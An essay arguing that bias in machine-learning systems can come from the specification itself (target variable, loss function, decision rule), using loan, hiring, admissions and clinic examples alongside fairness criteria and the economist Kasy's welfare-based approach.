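# Whether bias can originate in a system's specification rather than its data or algorithms

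## The parts of a learning system and what its specification fixes

In machine learning, programmers collect records of past cases and run a procedure that finds a rule to fit them, rather than writing the rule themselves. Banks use such rules to choose among loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. Some of these systems give worse results to one group than to another, and critics call them biased, a word with several meanings. The usual explanations are that the records are wrong or leave people out, or that the program contains an error or works badly for some groups.

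A system's specification is a third possible source of bias, besides its data and its algorithm. Before anyone collects records or writes code, someone has to decide what the program should predict and how the prediction should be used. The question is whether that decision alone can make a system biased, so that even with accurate records and a correctly working algorithm, outcomes are unequal because the system does what its makers built it to do. If so, a bank could find nothing wrong with its data or code and still have a biased system. To answer the question, we need to distinguish the parts of such a system, and a loan decision is simple enough to show them all.

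### A loan decision, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to automate part of its lending. For each past borrower, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$, it has a list $x_i$ of *features*, which are facts known at the time of the application, such as income, property and credit history. It also has a record $y_i$ of the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Repayment is the *target variable*, the quantity the bank wants to predict, and $y_i$ is the *label* for borrower $i$. Learning from labeled examples is called *supervised learning*.

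The bank now looks for a function $f$, the *model*, which takes an applicant's features and returns a number close to the label. "Close" needs a definition, and the *loss function* supplies one: it is a formula that scores the model's errors. A common choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. Training means searching for the function with the smallest average loss on the past cases:

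$$f^* = \underset{f \in \Omega}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of functions that the engineers are willing to consider. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) points out that infinitely many functions fit any given data set perfectly, and that most of these memorise the old cases and go wrong on new ones. So the engineers restrict the search, for instance to linear functions or to neural networks of a certain size.

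The loss function determines what the model's output means. If 80 of 100 past borrowers with identical features repaid, the model has to give all 100 the same number $p$. Their total squared loss is $80(1-p)^2 + 20p^2$, which is smallest at $p = 0.8$, the share who repaid, so a model with this loss estimates the probability of repayment. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the total for $p$ between 0 and 1 is $80(1-p) + 20p$, or $80 - 60p$, which is smallest at $p = 1$. Although the records are the same and neither model has a bug, the second model reports the majority outcome and treats all 100 borrowers as certain to repay.

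The bank also needs a *decision rule* to turn predictions into approvals and refusals. If a repaid loan earns it 10 and a default costs it 30, lending is profitable on average when $10p > 30(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 0.75, so applicants with a prediction of 0.8 are approved. If a default costs 60, the threshold rises to about 0.86 and the same applicants are refused. A bank that has funds for only 200 loans a month might instead rank everyone by predicted repayment and lend to the top 200. Whether an applicant gets a loan then depends partly on who else applied that month.

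### Goal, specification, data and pipeline

People ordinarily call all of this "the algorithm", which hides differences that matter here. The *goal* is what the bank's managers want before anyone has made it measurable, such as sound lending or more customers without more bad debt. The *specification* is the goal made exact. The *data* are the records. The *pipeline* is the series of steps that carry out the specification, from preparing the data through training, tuning and testing to deployment. The choice of $\Omega$ belongs to the pipeline, since the bank would normally accept any class of functions that predicted repayment well. The choice to predict repayment belongs to the specification. People dispute exactly where the specification ends and the data begin, since a label is a record, but of something that somebody chose. In the loan case the line is clear enough.

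A specification fixes at least six things, and for each of them the bank has a real choice.

| Element | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Whether the borrower repays | The bank's profit on the loan |
| Categories | Repaid or defaulted | Repaid on time, repaid late or defaulted |
| Permitted inputs | Income and credit history | Income, credit history and home address |
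| Loss function | Squared error | Squared error, with errors about defaulters counted five times |
| Constraints | At most 200 loans a month | Equal error rates for men and women |
| Decision rule | Lend when the prediction exceeds 0.75 | Rank the applicants and lend from the top |

Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one can change who gets a loan, even if the facts about the borrowers stay the same. For example, the target variable could be profit or repayment. A customer who pays late and runs up charges may be more profitable to the bank than one who repays early, so accurate models of profit and repayment could rank the two customers in opposite orders.

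The goal does not settle these choices, so somebody has to make them. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers translate "drive safely" into "always give way", so the car never makes its turn at a busy intersection. More generally, a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, whereas human preferences, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) observes, are vague, vary with context and leave many borderline cases unstated.

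### From "good employees" to sales figures

Hiring shows how this filling-in works. An employer wants software that finds good employees, but personnel files don't record who is "good." *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how employers tend to settle on a substitute. An employer might want personable sales staff, find that nobody can say how to measure personability, and use sales figures instead because they are easy to monitor. A "good" employee then becomes the person with the highest predicted sales. Sales figures are now a *proxy*, a measurable variable used in place of the one that matters, and the software's task is now to forecast sales.

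Other definitions were available, and they may favour different people. The legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines an employer who defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If poorer people live further from the city centre, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the definition puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do better work in other respects and the lateness records are perfectly accurate. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, that reasonable people will disagree about which definition of "good" to use, and that each definition can have a greater or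 smaller impact on legally protected groups. They concluded that designers can avoid those impacts only if they predict them at the outset.

Passi and Barocas found that settling on a definition was messier than managers weighing the options at a meeting and choosing one. One of them spent six months of 2017 working with the data scientists of a large American e-commerce company, and their paper describes a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people ("leads") who want to finance a car but have poor credit or little credit history. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good but agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this down to a lead whom the dealer could finance. Because dealers differ in whom they approve, the task became matching each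 person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

The team then ran short of data because few dealers reported their decisions back to CarCorp. It turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. To make the ranges easier to handle, the analysts used a rule of thumb from the trade that a score above 500 greatly improves the chance of approval. The task became predicting who scored above 500, and the models could not do it. For people in the range from 476 to 525, where the cut-off falls, they did at best slightly better than random guessing. The company eventually halted the project.

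The stated goal remained better leads throughout. Yet nearly everyone has some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching version, whereas a person with a credit score below 500 might never reach one under the credit-score version. Matching is not necessarily fairer, though. Passi and Barocas note that it caters to dealers' existing preferences, including their prejudices, while the cut-off might send them customers they would otherwise have passed over. The project moved from one version to the other because of the supply of data and the price of getting more, and the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version. Passi and Barocas chose this abandoned project because the work of formulating the problem was easy to see in it, although they report similar dynamics in other projects at the same company. The case is good evidence of how specifications come about, but it doesn't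 show how often they harm anyone.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

AI safety researchers have terms for this kind of mismatch. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind distinguished three specifications. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want. The *design specification* is what they write down and build the system from. The *revealed specification* is what best describes the system's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) summarises the three as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

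Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the ideal, design and revealed specifications with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is how the robot then behaves in a real kitchen, which may expose a mistake in the formula. Their real-world example is a résumé-screening tool that Amazon developed. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates. The tool learned from the résumés of people Amazon had hired before, so its objective was to give high ratings to candidates who resembled them, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner count this as a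 misspecification, though one could also blame the hiring records.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" for a gap between the ideal and design specifications. When the gap is between the design and revealed specifications, the designers wrote down the right thing but training produced something else. The distinction is useful for tracing bias because a flawed design specification has to be rewritten, and better training will not fix it. Applying the distinction takes some work, because the source of a failure is not always obvious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which concerns much larger dangers than unfair lending, warns against automatically blaming the objective when a system fails, since the failure may lie in the learning, the execution, or an interaction between these and the objective. Every specification is incomplete, and the paper adds that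 incompleteness does not by itself make a specification dangerous.

A system can also cause harm when its ideal, design and revealed specifications coincide. Suppose the bank wants only profit, specifies profit exactly, and gets a system that maximises it. If the system shuts some group out of credit, there is no gap between the specifications to criticise, and the complaint has to be about what the bank wanted. Rudner and Toner allow for this when they say that a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for instance because the designer is indifferent to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a separate term, *validation*, for checking that a specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Those needs can differ, so a specification that serves the lender well may not serve society.

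### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a computer system can be biased by design predates current machine learning methods. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) opens with the airline reservation systems of the 1980s. Travel agents in the United States relied mostly on two of them, American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo, and most other airlines complained to the antitrust division of the Justice Department. One complaint concerned the order in which flights appeared. Both systems favoured journeys on a single carrier. If a traveller from Phoenix to London took American as far as New York, American's onward flight would appear above a British carrier's, other things being equal, even though the passenger had to change planes and clear customs either way. A screen held between two and five options, and agents booked 90% of their tickets from the first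 screen, so a slightly lower place in the list could lose an airline a great deal of business.

Foreign airlines with few or no flights inside the United States would rank lower even if the flight times were correct and the software sorted exactly as its programmers intended. In the terms used above, the bias came from the decision rule. Friedman and Nissenbaum divide bias differently, by whether it comes from existing social attitudes, technical constraints or a change in how people use a system. They put much of the blame on the small screen, which made the order of the list so important. They also observe that the same preference would cause no systematic unfairness among airlines that all flew only domestic routes. But their catalogue, based on 17 systems, includes a client who writes racial prejudice into the specifications for loan-approval software.

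Barocas and Selbst brought the point to machine learning in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law article posted in 2014 and published in 2016. Their list of ways a learning system can discriminate without anyone intending it begins with the definition of the target variable and its categories, before mislabelled examples and skewed samples. The article is best known, though, for its claim that an algorithm is only as good as its data.

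The term *specification bias* came later, in 2020, when Hellström and colleagues proposed it for bias in the choice of a learning task's inputs and outputs, including the features, the target variable and the categories of each. They say that a target such as "creditworthiness" introduces extra bias because the designers have to invent the concept before they can predict it. They argue that not all specification bias is bad, and that some is unavoidable because the alternative would be to observe everything observable. They classify it under data generation, along with measurement and sampling errors, but place the shape of the loss function under learning.

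That classification is unhelpful for asking whether bias can arise when the data are accurate. The loan example also suggests that the list is too short, since the loss function and the decision rule can change who gets a loan just as the target variable can. A more useful definition of specification bias covers every part of the specification but includes only bias that remains when the data are accurate and the pipeline does exactly what the specification requires.

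## What it means to call a system biased

The definition of specification bias just given does not explain the word "bias", and whether any system can have such a bias depends on what the word means. The word entered English in the 1500s, and its modern uses come from lawn bowls. Makers weighted one side of the ball so that it rolled in a curve, and this built-in pull was its bias. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, who tells this history in his book *Bias* (2022), observes that many current uses keep the idea of something pulled away from the path it would otherwise take. Calling software biased therefore requires a standard from which it departs, and people use several different standards.

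*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the paper's example, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, so both occupations are biased by that statistical standard. Whether either is morally biased depends on how jobs ought to be distributed, which employment figures alone cannot determine. Danks and London therefore argue that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative until the accuser says which standard it violates.

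### Inductive and statistical bias

In machine learning, "bias" often describes something harmless. The bank's engineers searched only a limited set of functions, $\Omega$. This kind of restriction is called an *inductive bias* because it favours some rules over others on grounds other than the evidence. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program without one could not generalise. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares inductive bias to the assumption in human vision that light comes from above. This assumption makes some flat, shaded drawings appear to have bumps and hollows, but it serves people well outdoors.

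Every learning system has inductive bias, so its presence alone is no reason to object to a system, but it can still do harm in a particular case. Johnson imagines a program that compares applicants for graduate study in mathematics with successful past students, most of them men. The program rejects a woman called Mary because she isn't similar enough to those students.

*Statistical bias* is systematic error against a true value. Let $M$ be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not, and let $\hat m(x)$ be the model's estimate for applicants with features $x$. The economist Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives the standard breakdown of the expected squared error:

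$$E\left[(M-\hat m(x))^2 \mid X=x\right] = \mathrm{Var}(M \mid X=x) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat m(x)) + \left(E[\hat m(x)] - E[M \mid X=x]\right)^2$$

The first term on the right is the variation among people who look identical in the records, which no model can remove. The second is how much the estimate would vary between training samples. The last is the squared bias. If 80% of these applicants repay, and models trained on many different samples give them 0.7 on average, the bias is −0.1. Engineers sometimes accept a little bias deliberately because doing so can reduce the variation between samples enough to lower the total error.

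Statistical bias also depends on which quantity one takes as the truth. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* gives the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test. A score is an unbiased measure of how good someone is at taking the SAT, and can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as future performance at college. Similarly, a model might forecast patients' medical costs without bias but give biased estimates of how much care they need.

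### Unequal errors across groups

Complaints about biased software usually concern groups, and a small overall average error can hide large differences between groups. Let $A$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of another, let $S$ be the model's score, and let $D$ be 1 if the bank approves the loan. Researchers have proposed many criteria for comparing the groups, and these are among the most common.

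| Criterion | Requirement | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | $E[M \mid S=s, A=1] = E[M \mid S=s, A=0]$ for every score $s$ | Applicants with the same score repay equally often in both groups |
| Predictive parity | $E[M \mid D=1, A=1] = E[M \mid D=1, A=0]$ | Approved applicants repay equally often in both groups |
| Equal true positive rates | $E[D \mid M=1, A=1] = E[D \mid M=1, A=0]$ | Those who would repay are equally likely to get a loan |
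| Equal false positive rates | $E[D \mid M=0, A=1] = E[D \mid M=0, A=0]$ | Those who would default are equally likely to get a loan |
| Demographic parity | $E[D \mid A=1] = E[D \mid A=0]$ | The bank approves the same share of each group |

A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and the model gives everyone a score of either 0.9 or 0.5. In both groups, 90% of those who score 0.9 would repay and 50% of those who score 0.5 would, so the scores are calibrated. The bank makes money only on applicants who score above 0.75, so it approves those with 0.9, who number 80 in group 0 and 40 in group 1.

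| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Would repay | 82 | 66 |
| Of these, approved | 72 (88%) | 36 (55%) |
| Would default | 18 | 34 |
| Of these, approved | 8 (44%) | 4 (12%) |

An auditor who checks calibration or predictive parity will find nothing wrong, but one who compares true positive rates will find that a person who would repay has an 88% chance of getting a loan in one group and a 55% chance in the other.

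Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable outside special cases. Kasy gives a simplified proof that divides each group into four cells, according to whether people would repay and whether the bank approves them. If approved applicants repay equally often in both groups, and so do refused applicants, then both groups have the same ratio of repayers to defaulters within each decision. If true and false positive rates are also equal, both groups have the same ratio of approvals to refusals among repayers and among defaulters. As long as at least three of the cells contain people, these ratios determine each cell's share of the group, because the shares add up to 1. The two groups must then have the same share in every cell, and therefore the same overall repayment rate. So when repayment rates differ and the bank's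 decisions are imperfect, at least one of the criteria must fail.

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) concludes that most decision systems have to be unfair by some standard that is legitimate in at least some settings. It adds that unequal treatment can be fair, as when a hospital gives more resources to patients at higher risk.

The conflict over error rates disappears when prediction is perfect. If the bank approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and every approved applicant repays. Only demographic parity fails, because the bank approves 82% of one group and 66% of the other. So if bias means error against the specified target, a perfect predictor of that target cannot be biased, even if everyone would find the target outrageous. Anyone who calls such a system biased must appeal to a standard other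 than the target.

### Departure from a norm

The central idea of Kelly's theory, as quoted in Kishore's (2024) review of *Bias*, is that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". When calling something biased is a criticism, the norm must be genuine, rather than a convention or a statistical regularity. Kishore gives the example of an Uber driver who cancels every booking from a Black woman and accepts all the others. The driver systematically departs from a moral norm against discrimination.

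Departures like this can occur without prejudice or any mistake in the records. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, then took longer than expected to hire enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers at first, so children with surnames beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late, even though the boards had the right names and sorted them correctly. Stinson also once supervised a university examination in which alphabetical order put about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian, in the same hall. Nobody lost anything, because that hall had the same desks and lighting as the others. If the norm is that a child's schooling should not depend on ancestry, or on something that closely tracks it, only the school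 boards departed from it.

Critics have found counterexamples to Kelly's account. Somebody who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from a standard of correctness, but hardly anyone would call that person biased. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who consistently blames the attacking player for collisions that are the defender's fault. The referee does this equally to both teams, so the mistake shows incompetence but favours nobody. Kelly replies that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use, not listing necessary and sufficient conditions. For decisions about people, a simpler remedy is to require that the departure put someone at a disadvantage relative to others. The school boards' rule meets that condition, unlike the referee's error.

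Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker doubts that it does in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), while Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not every neutral use is a misuse. Machine learning researchers will keep using the term "inductive bias" either way, and the adjective "inductive" is enough to prevent confusion.

The account does explain why arguments about bias are hard to settle. As Johnson notes, people who disagree about which norms are genuine will disagree about what is biased. They can disagree even if they agree on every fact about the data and the code.

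An outside standard need not be a moral one. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, proposes judging a system by the aim that makes it the kind of thing it is. A search engine's aim is to return relevant results, even if the company that owns it wants profit. In 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s, but stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. The European Union later fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors, including Foundem. If a company specified its search engine to maximise revenue, promoting its own products could fully satisfy the specification and still depart from relevance. Phillips-Brown does not think such a departure is bad in itself. He argues that no search engine can rank by relevance alone, because relevance has several dimensions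 with no correct weighting. For him, the question is which other values should influence the ranking.

### Fairness by the decision maker's standard

Kasy argues that most of the fairness criteria computer scientists use measure departures from the decision maker's own objective, such as profit, rather than from an outside moral standard. He introduces the argument with two imaginary cases.

A company uses an algorithm to predict which employees will add most to its profits, so that it can promote them. It promotes Emily and Greg, who are White, but not Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black. An audit finds that the algorithm rated Lakisha as more likely than her colleagues to have children and Jamal as more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not discriminatory, since it maximises profit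 as intended.

In the other case, a university admits students according to their predicted grades. Because minority students have long been underrepresented, it applies different cut-offs to different demographic groups. John, a rejected White applicant, complains. An auditor concludes that the system is biased because it treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

To show what these verdicts have in common, Kasy sets out a simple model of hiring. Each candidate would contribute an amount $M$ to profits and costs the employer a wage $w$. The employer cannot observe $M$, but it knows the candidate's features $X$ and can work out the expected contribution $m(X) = E[M \mid X]$. If it hires people with features $X$ with probability $d(X)$, its expected profit is $E[d(X)(m(X)-w)]$. This is largest when it hires everyone whose expected productivity exceeds the wage, and nobody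 else:

$$d^*(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(X) > w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When two candidates differ only in their group, an employer that sometimes rejects people like the more productive one and sometimes hires people like the less productive one could raise its profit by hiring more of the former and fewer of the latter. If the employer gives up that profit because it dislikes a group, economists call its behavior *taste-based discrimination*, an idea Gary Becker introduced in 1957. Predictive parity follows from the same reasoning in the simplest version of the model, where the employer knows only the candidates' group.

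In *statistical discrimination*, by contrast, the employer uses group membership because it helps to predict productivity. If women with a given CV can on average work fewer late evenings than men with the same CV, and late evenings are profitable, an employer that takes sex into account will earn more. A test for lost profit will therefore find nothing wrong, however much the practice harms the women. The economist's verdict on the promotion system misses such harm too, because the predictions about children and elderly relatives increase the company's profits.

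Kasy finds the same pattern in other criteria. Equal true and false positive rates compare only people with the same $M$, so they permit unequal treatment of people whose $M$ differs. $M$ measures only a person's contribution to what the employer wants. Demographic parity is an exception because it compares whole groups regardless of $M$.

He supports this with a theorem for the case in which $M$ is either 0 or 1 and the wage lies between them. An employer who could see $M$ would hire exactly the candidates with $M=1$. The profit that a real employer loses by comparison is its *regret*:

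$$R = (1-w)\,P(M=1, D=0) + w\,P(M=0, D=1)$$

It loses $1-w$ for each productive candidate it turns away and $w$ for each unproductive one it hires. The gap between the two groups' true positive rates (setting $m=1$) or false positive rates (setting $m=0$) is then at most

$$\frac{R}{\min(w,\,1-w)}\left(\frac{1}{P(A=1, M=m)} + \frac{1}{P(A=0, M=m)}\right)$$

A similar bound holds for predictive parity. Suppose $w$ is 0.5, each combination of group and productivity makes up a quarter of the candidates, and the employer gets 1% of its decisions wrong. Regret is then 0.005, so the gap is at most 8 percentage points. As regret goes to zero, the gaps and the conflict between the criteria disappear.

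The theorem is weaker than the claim that maximising profit implies fairness. Regret compares the employer with one that has perfect foresight, and few employers come close. The bank with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 made the most profitable decisions its scores allowed, yet its true positive rates differed by 33 percentage points. Kasy himself gives an example in which police search cars for drugs as efficiently as possible, yet find drugs in every car they search from one group and in only three-quarters of those from the other. The bound is also useless for small groups. If productive members of a group make up only 1% of candidates, the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points even when only 1% of decisions are wrong.

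Requiring equal error rates sometimes forces a profit-seeking employer to do things it would rather not do. But Kasy is right that when predictions are very good, these criteria give no grounds for objection, whatever the system predicts. They therefore cannot be used to judge whether the target itself was fair.

### Effects on welfare

Kasy instead proposes judging decisions by their effects on the people who receive them. Let $Y^1$ be a person's welfare if promoted and $Y^0$ their welfare if not. An evaluator estimates how welfare would be distributed under each possible rule, then compares the rules by the average of $v(Y)$. The function $v$ rises more slowly as people become better off, so benefits to people who have less count for more. For example, if $v$ is the square root and $Y$ is income in thousands, a rise from 36 to 49 increases $v(Y)$ by 1, while an equally large rise from 100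 to 113 increases it by only 0.63. By this measure, the promotion system may do badly even though its predictions are excellent, and the university's different cut-offs may do well.

This approach requires hard decisions about whose welfare counts, how to measure it, and how much extra weight to give the worse off. Kasy lists these choices without claiming to settle them, and allows that the decision maker's profit could also get some weight. People who think a promotion is a reward for good work will also object to awarding it according to need, but their objection concerns justice, which is what the debate should be about.

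Kasy reserves the word "bias" for distorted predictions rather than applying it to everything that lowers welfare. He regards such distortions as one of many possible causes of inequality. Another, in his view, is a notion of merit that works against some groups because of past disadvantage. An algorithm can be free of bias in his sense and still make inequality worse.

### The case for a narrow meaning

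Others also prefer to reserve "bias" for errors. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, quotes a European Commission definition of bias as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". By that definition, a system that makes no errors is unbiased, even if its results are harsh.

Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, defend the restriction with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers surveyed every child in the world and trained a model on the results to design a single curriculum. A physically disabled boy in suburban Africa and a selectively mute girl in urban Europe would have to learn the same things at the same speed as everyone else. No group is missing from the data, and neither the measurements nor the algorithm is at fault. They write that the real problem is discrimination, though most people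 would probably call the model biased.

Reserving "bias" for errors has several advantages. Engineers who hear that a system is biased will look for an error, and if there isn't one, they may waste months or start tampering with accurate predictions. Calling the objective unjust directs the complaint at the managers who chose it. The narrow meaning also separates the factual question of whether a system makes errors from the moral question of whether its objective is just, which tests can't answer. English has other words for the moral charge. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) distinguishes discrimination, which concerns membership of a social group, from unfairness, which covers any violation of principles of justice.

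The narrow meaning is difficult to maintain. Lindloff and Siegert themselves end up classifying discrimination as the bad form of "social bias". Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, use Kelly's theory to argue that bias is what all wrongful discrimination has in common. If they are right, a charge of bias cannot be separated so neatly from a charge of discrimination. "Unbiased" is also a word of praise. The economist in the promotion case may be right that the company has lost no profit, but the company will quote the verdict of "unbiased" as proof that it treated Lakisha and Jamal properly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects more generally that defining bias as a gap between a result and the truth leaves out both the harm and the social conditions behind it.

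Restricting the word to errors does not produce a value-free standard either, because someone must choose what counts as an error. Danks and London (2017) listed five sources of bias: training data, the use of particular information, the processing, use in the wrong setting, and misinterpretation of the output. This list omitted the choice of objective, which Fazelpour and Danks (2021) put first in *Algorithmic bias*. Their example is a university that predicts "student success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, defining success by first-year grades and using the predictions to allocate places or financial aid may put them at a disadvantage that second-year grades would avoid. Using the same predictions to decide who gets extra support may benefit those students. A test of predictive accuracy would give the same result for both uses.

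### The two cases under each sense

If the company and the university both have accurate records and forecasts that are right on average, whether we call them biased depends on which meaning of "biased" we use.

| Sense of bias | Promotion system | Admissions system |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | Present, as in any learning system | Present, as in any learning system |
| Statistical bias against the target | None | None |
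| Unequal error rates | Possible, since the forecasts are imperfect | Likely, since the groups face different cut-offs |
| Departure from a moral or legal norm | Yes, if likely care duties should not count against an employee | Yes, if equal predicted grades call for equal treatment; no, if the university ought to correct underrepresentation |

Kasy presents the economist and the auditor as following the same approach, but they use different standards. The economist compares the promotion system with what the company specified. The auditor cannot be doing the same, because the different cut-offs are part of the university's specification and the system applied them correctly. To find bias, the auditor has to assume that predicted grades are the only legitimate ground for admission. Like the norm that would protect Lakisha and Jamal, that norm comes from outside the specification and needs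 a defence.

From here on, "bias" without an adjective means a systematic departure, to some group's disadvantage, from a moral or legal norm whose authority does not come from the specification. Statistical bias, label bias and unequal error rates are referred to by those names. An unequal outcome alone does not show bias in this sense. Anyone who alleges bias has to state the norm and give reasons for it, and a person who accepts all the facts about a system but rejects the norm can consistently deny that the system is biased.

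## Why accurate data and a correct algorithm do not rule out bias

If bias is a departure from a norm that comes from outside the specification, a system can do exactly what its makers specified and still be biased. The argument has three premises:

1. Ideal training returns the best possible predictor of the specified target.
2. Acting on that predictor can put a group at a disadvantage that an outside norm condemns.
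3. Better data or a better algorithm only brings a system closer to that predictor.

If all three are true, some biases will survive any improvement to the records or the code. Their source must then be the specification.

Premise 1 follows from the breakdown of squared error given earlier. No model can remove the variation among people with the same features $x$, so under squared loss the best prediction of a target $Y$ is its average value among those people:

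$$f^*(x) = E[Y \mid X=x]$$

A different loss function gives a different predictor, but still a predictor of $Y$. Ideal training requires accurate, representative and plentiful records, a set of permitted functions $\Omega$ that contains $f^*$, and a search that finds $f^*$. Real training falls short on all of these, but we assume them here to identify problems that remain even when the data and algorithm have no faults.

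The formula does not assess whether $Y$ was worth predicting. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) imagine a police department that uses a model in hiring. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community. If the department chooses arrests as the target, the model will favour applicants who resemble the officers who are good at making arrests, and a more accurate model will do so more reliably.

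### A care programme with 20 places

Premise 2 is only that such a disadvantage can happen, so one example is enough to establish it. Suppose a clinic has 40 patients in two groups of 20. In each group, 10 patients are severely ill and 10 are moderately ill. The clinic has 20 places in a programme of extra care and wants to give them to the sickest patients. Because it has good billing records, it trains a model to predict each patient's yearly cost. The predictions are accurate to the dollar, and the clinic offers the places to the patients with the highest predicted costs.

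| Patients | Yearly cost of each | Places if the clinic ranks by cost | Places if it ranks by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 10 severely ill | $10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Group 1, 10 moderately ill | $7,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2, 10 severely ill | $6,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Group 2, 10 moderately ill | $4,000 | 0 | 0 |

Group 1 gets all 20 places, and its moderately ill patients come ahead of severely ill patients in group 2. Most people would accept that sicker patients should come first in a programme like this, whatever their group. The ranking violates that norm even though every bill is correct and the model makes no errors. If the clinic ranked by severity instead, each group would get 10 places.

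The clinic's managers also have a complaint, because the target they chose does not achieve their goal. Only half of the 20 sickest patients got a place.

A target can also miss the goal in subtler ways. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1995 project in which a team that included Rich Caruana built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted which patients would die, and one of them learned the rule that having asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule described the records correctly, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. But a hospital that relied on these predictions would have given asthmatics low priority for admission,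 depriving them of the care that had lowered their risk.

Tal sees no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, but the records showed who died under the care they actually received. Tal calls this kind of mismatch *target specification bias* and argues that it persists even when the labels are perfect. It is also harder to fix than the clinic's mistake. The clinic can switch from cost to severity, but no hospital has records of what would have happened under equal treatment, and collecting them would mean withholding special treatment from asthmatics. Someone has to infer the missing outcomes from the existing records and assumptions about how treatment works.

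Tal's term covers only cases in which the target differs from what the decision makers want to know. To see why specification bias is broader, change the clinic's goal. Suppose the programme saves 20% of each participant's yearly cost, and a new owner wants only savings. The clinic again ranks patients by cost, which is now exactly right, because the most expensive patients save it the most. Ranking by cost saves

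$$0.2 \times (10 \times \$10{,}000 + 10 \times \$7{,}000) = \$34{,}000$$

and ranking by severity saves

$$0.2 \times (10 \times \$10{,}000 + 10 \times \$6{,}000) = \$32{,}000$$

The owner has no complaint, but Group 2 still gets no places. Its severely ill patients can still object that the clinic passed them over for people who were less ill, now to save an extra $200 per patient. Correcting the target will not help them because it already fits the owner's goal. They have to argue that the owner should want something besides savings, or should accept limits on how to pursue savings. They might lose that argument. A public health service that spent the extra $2,000 on treating other sick people would have a better defence than an owner who kept it.

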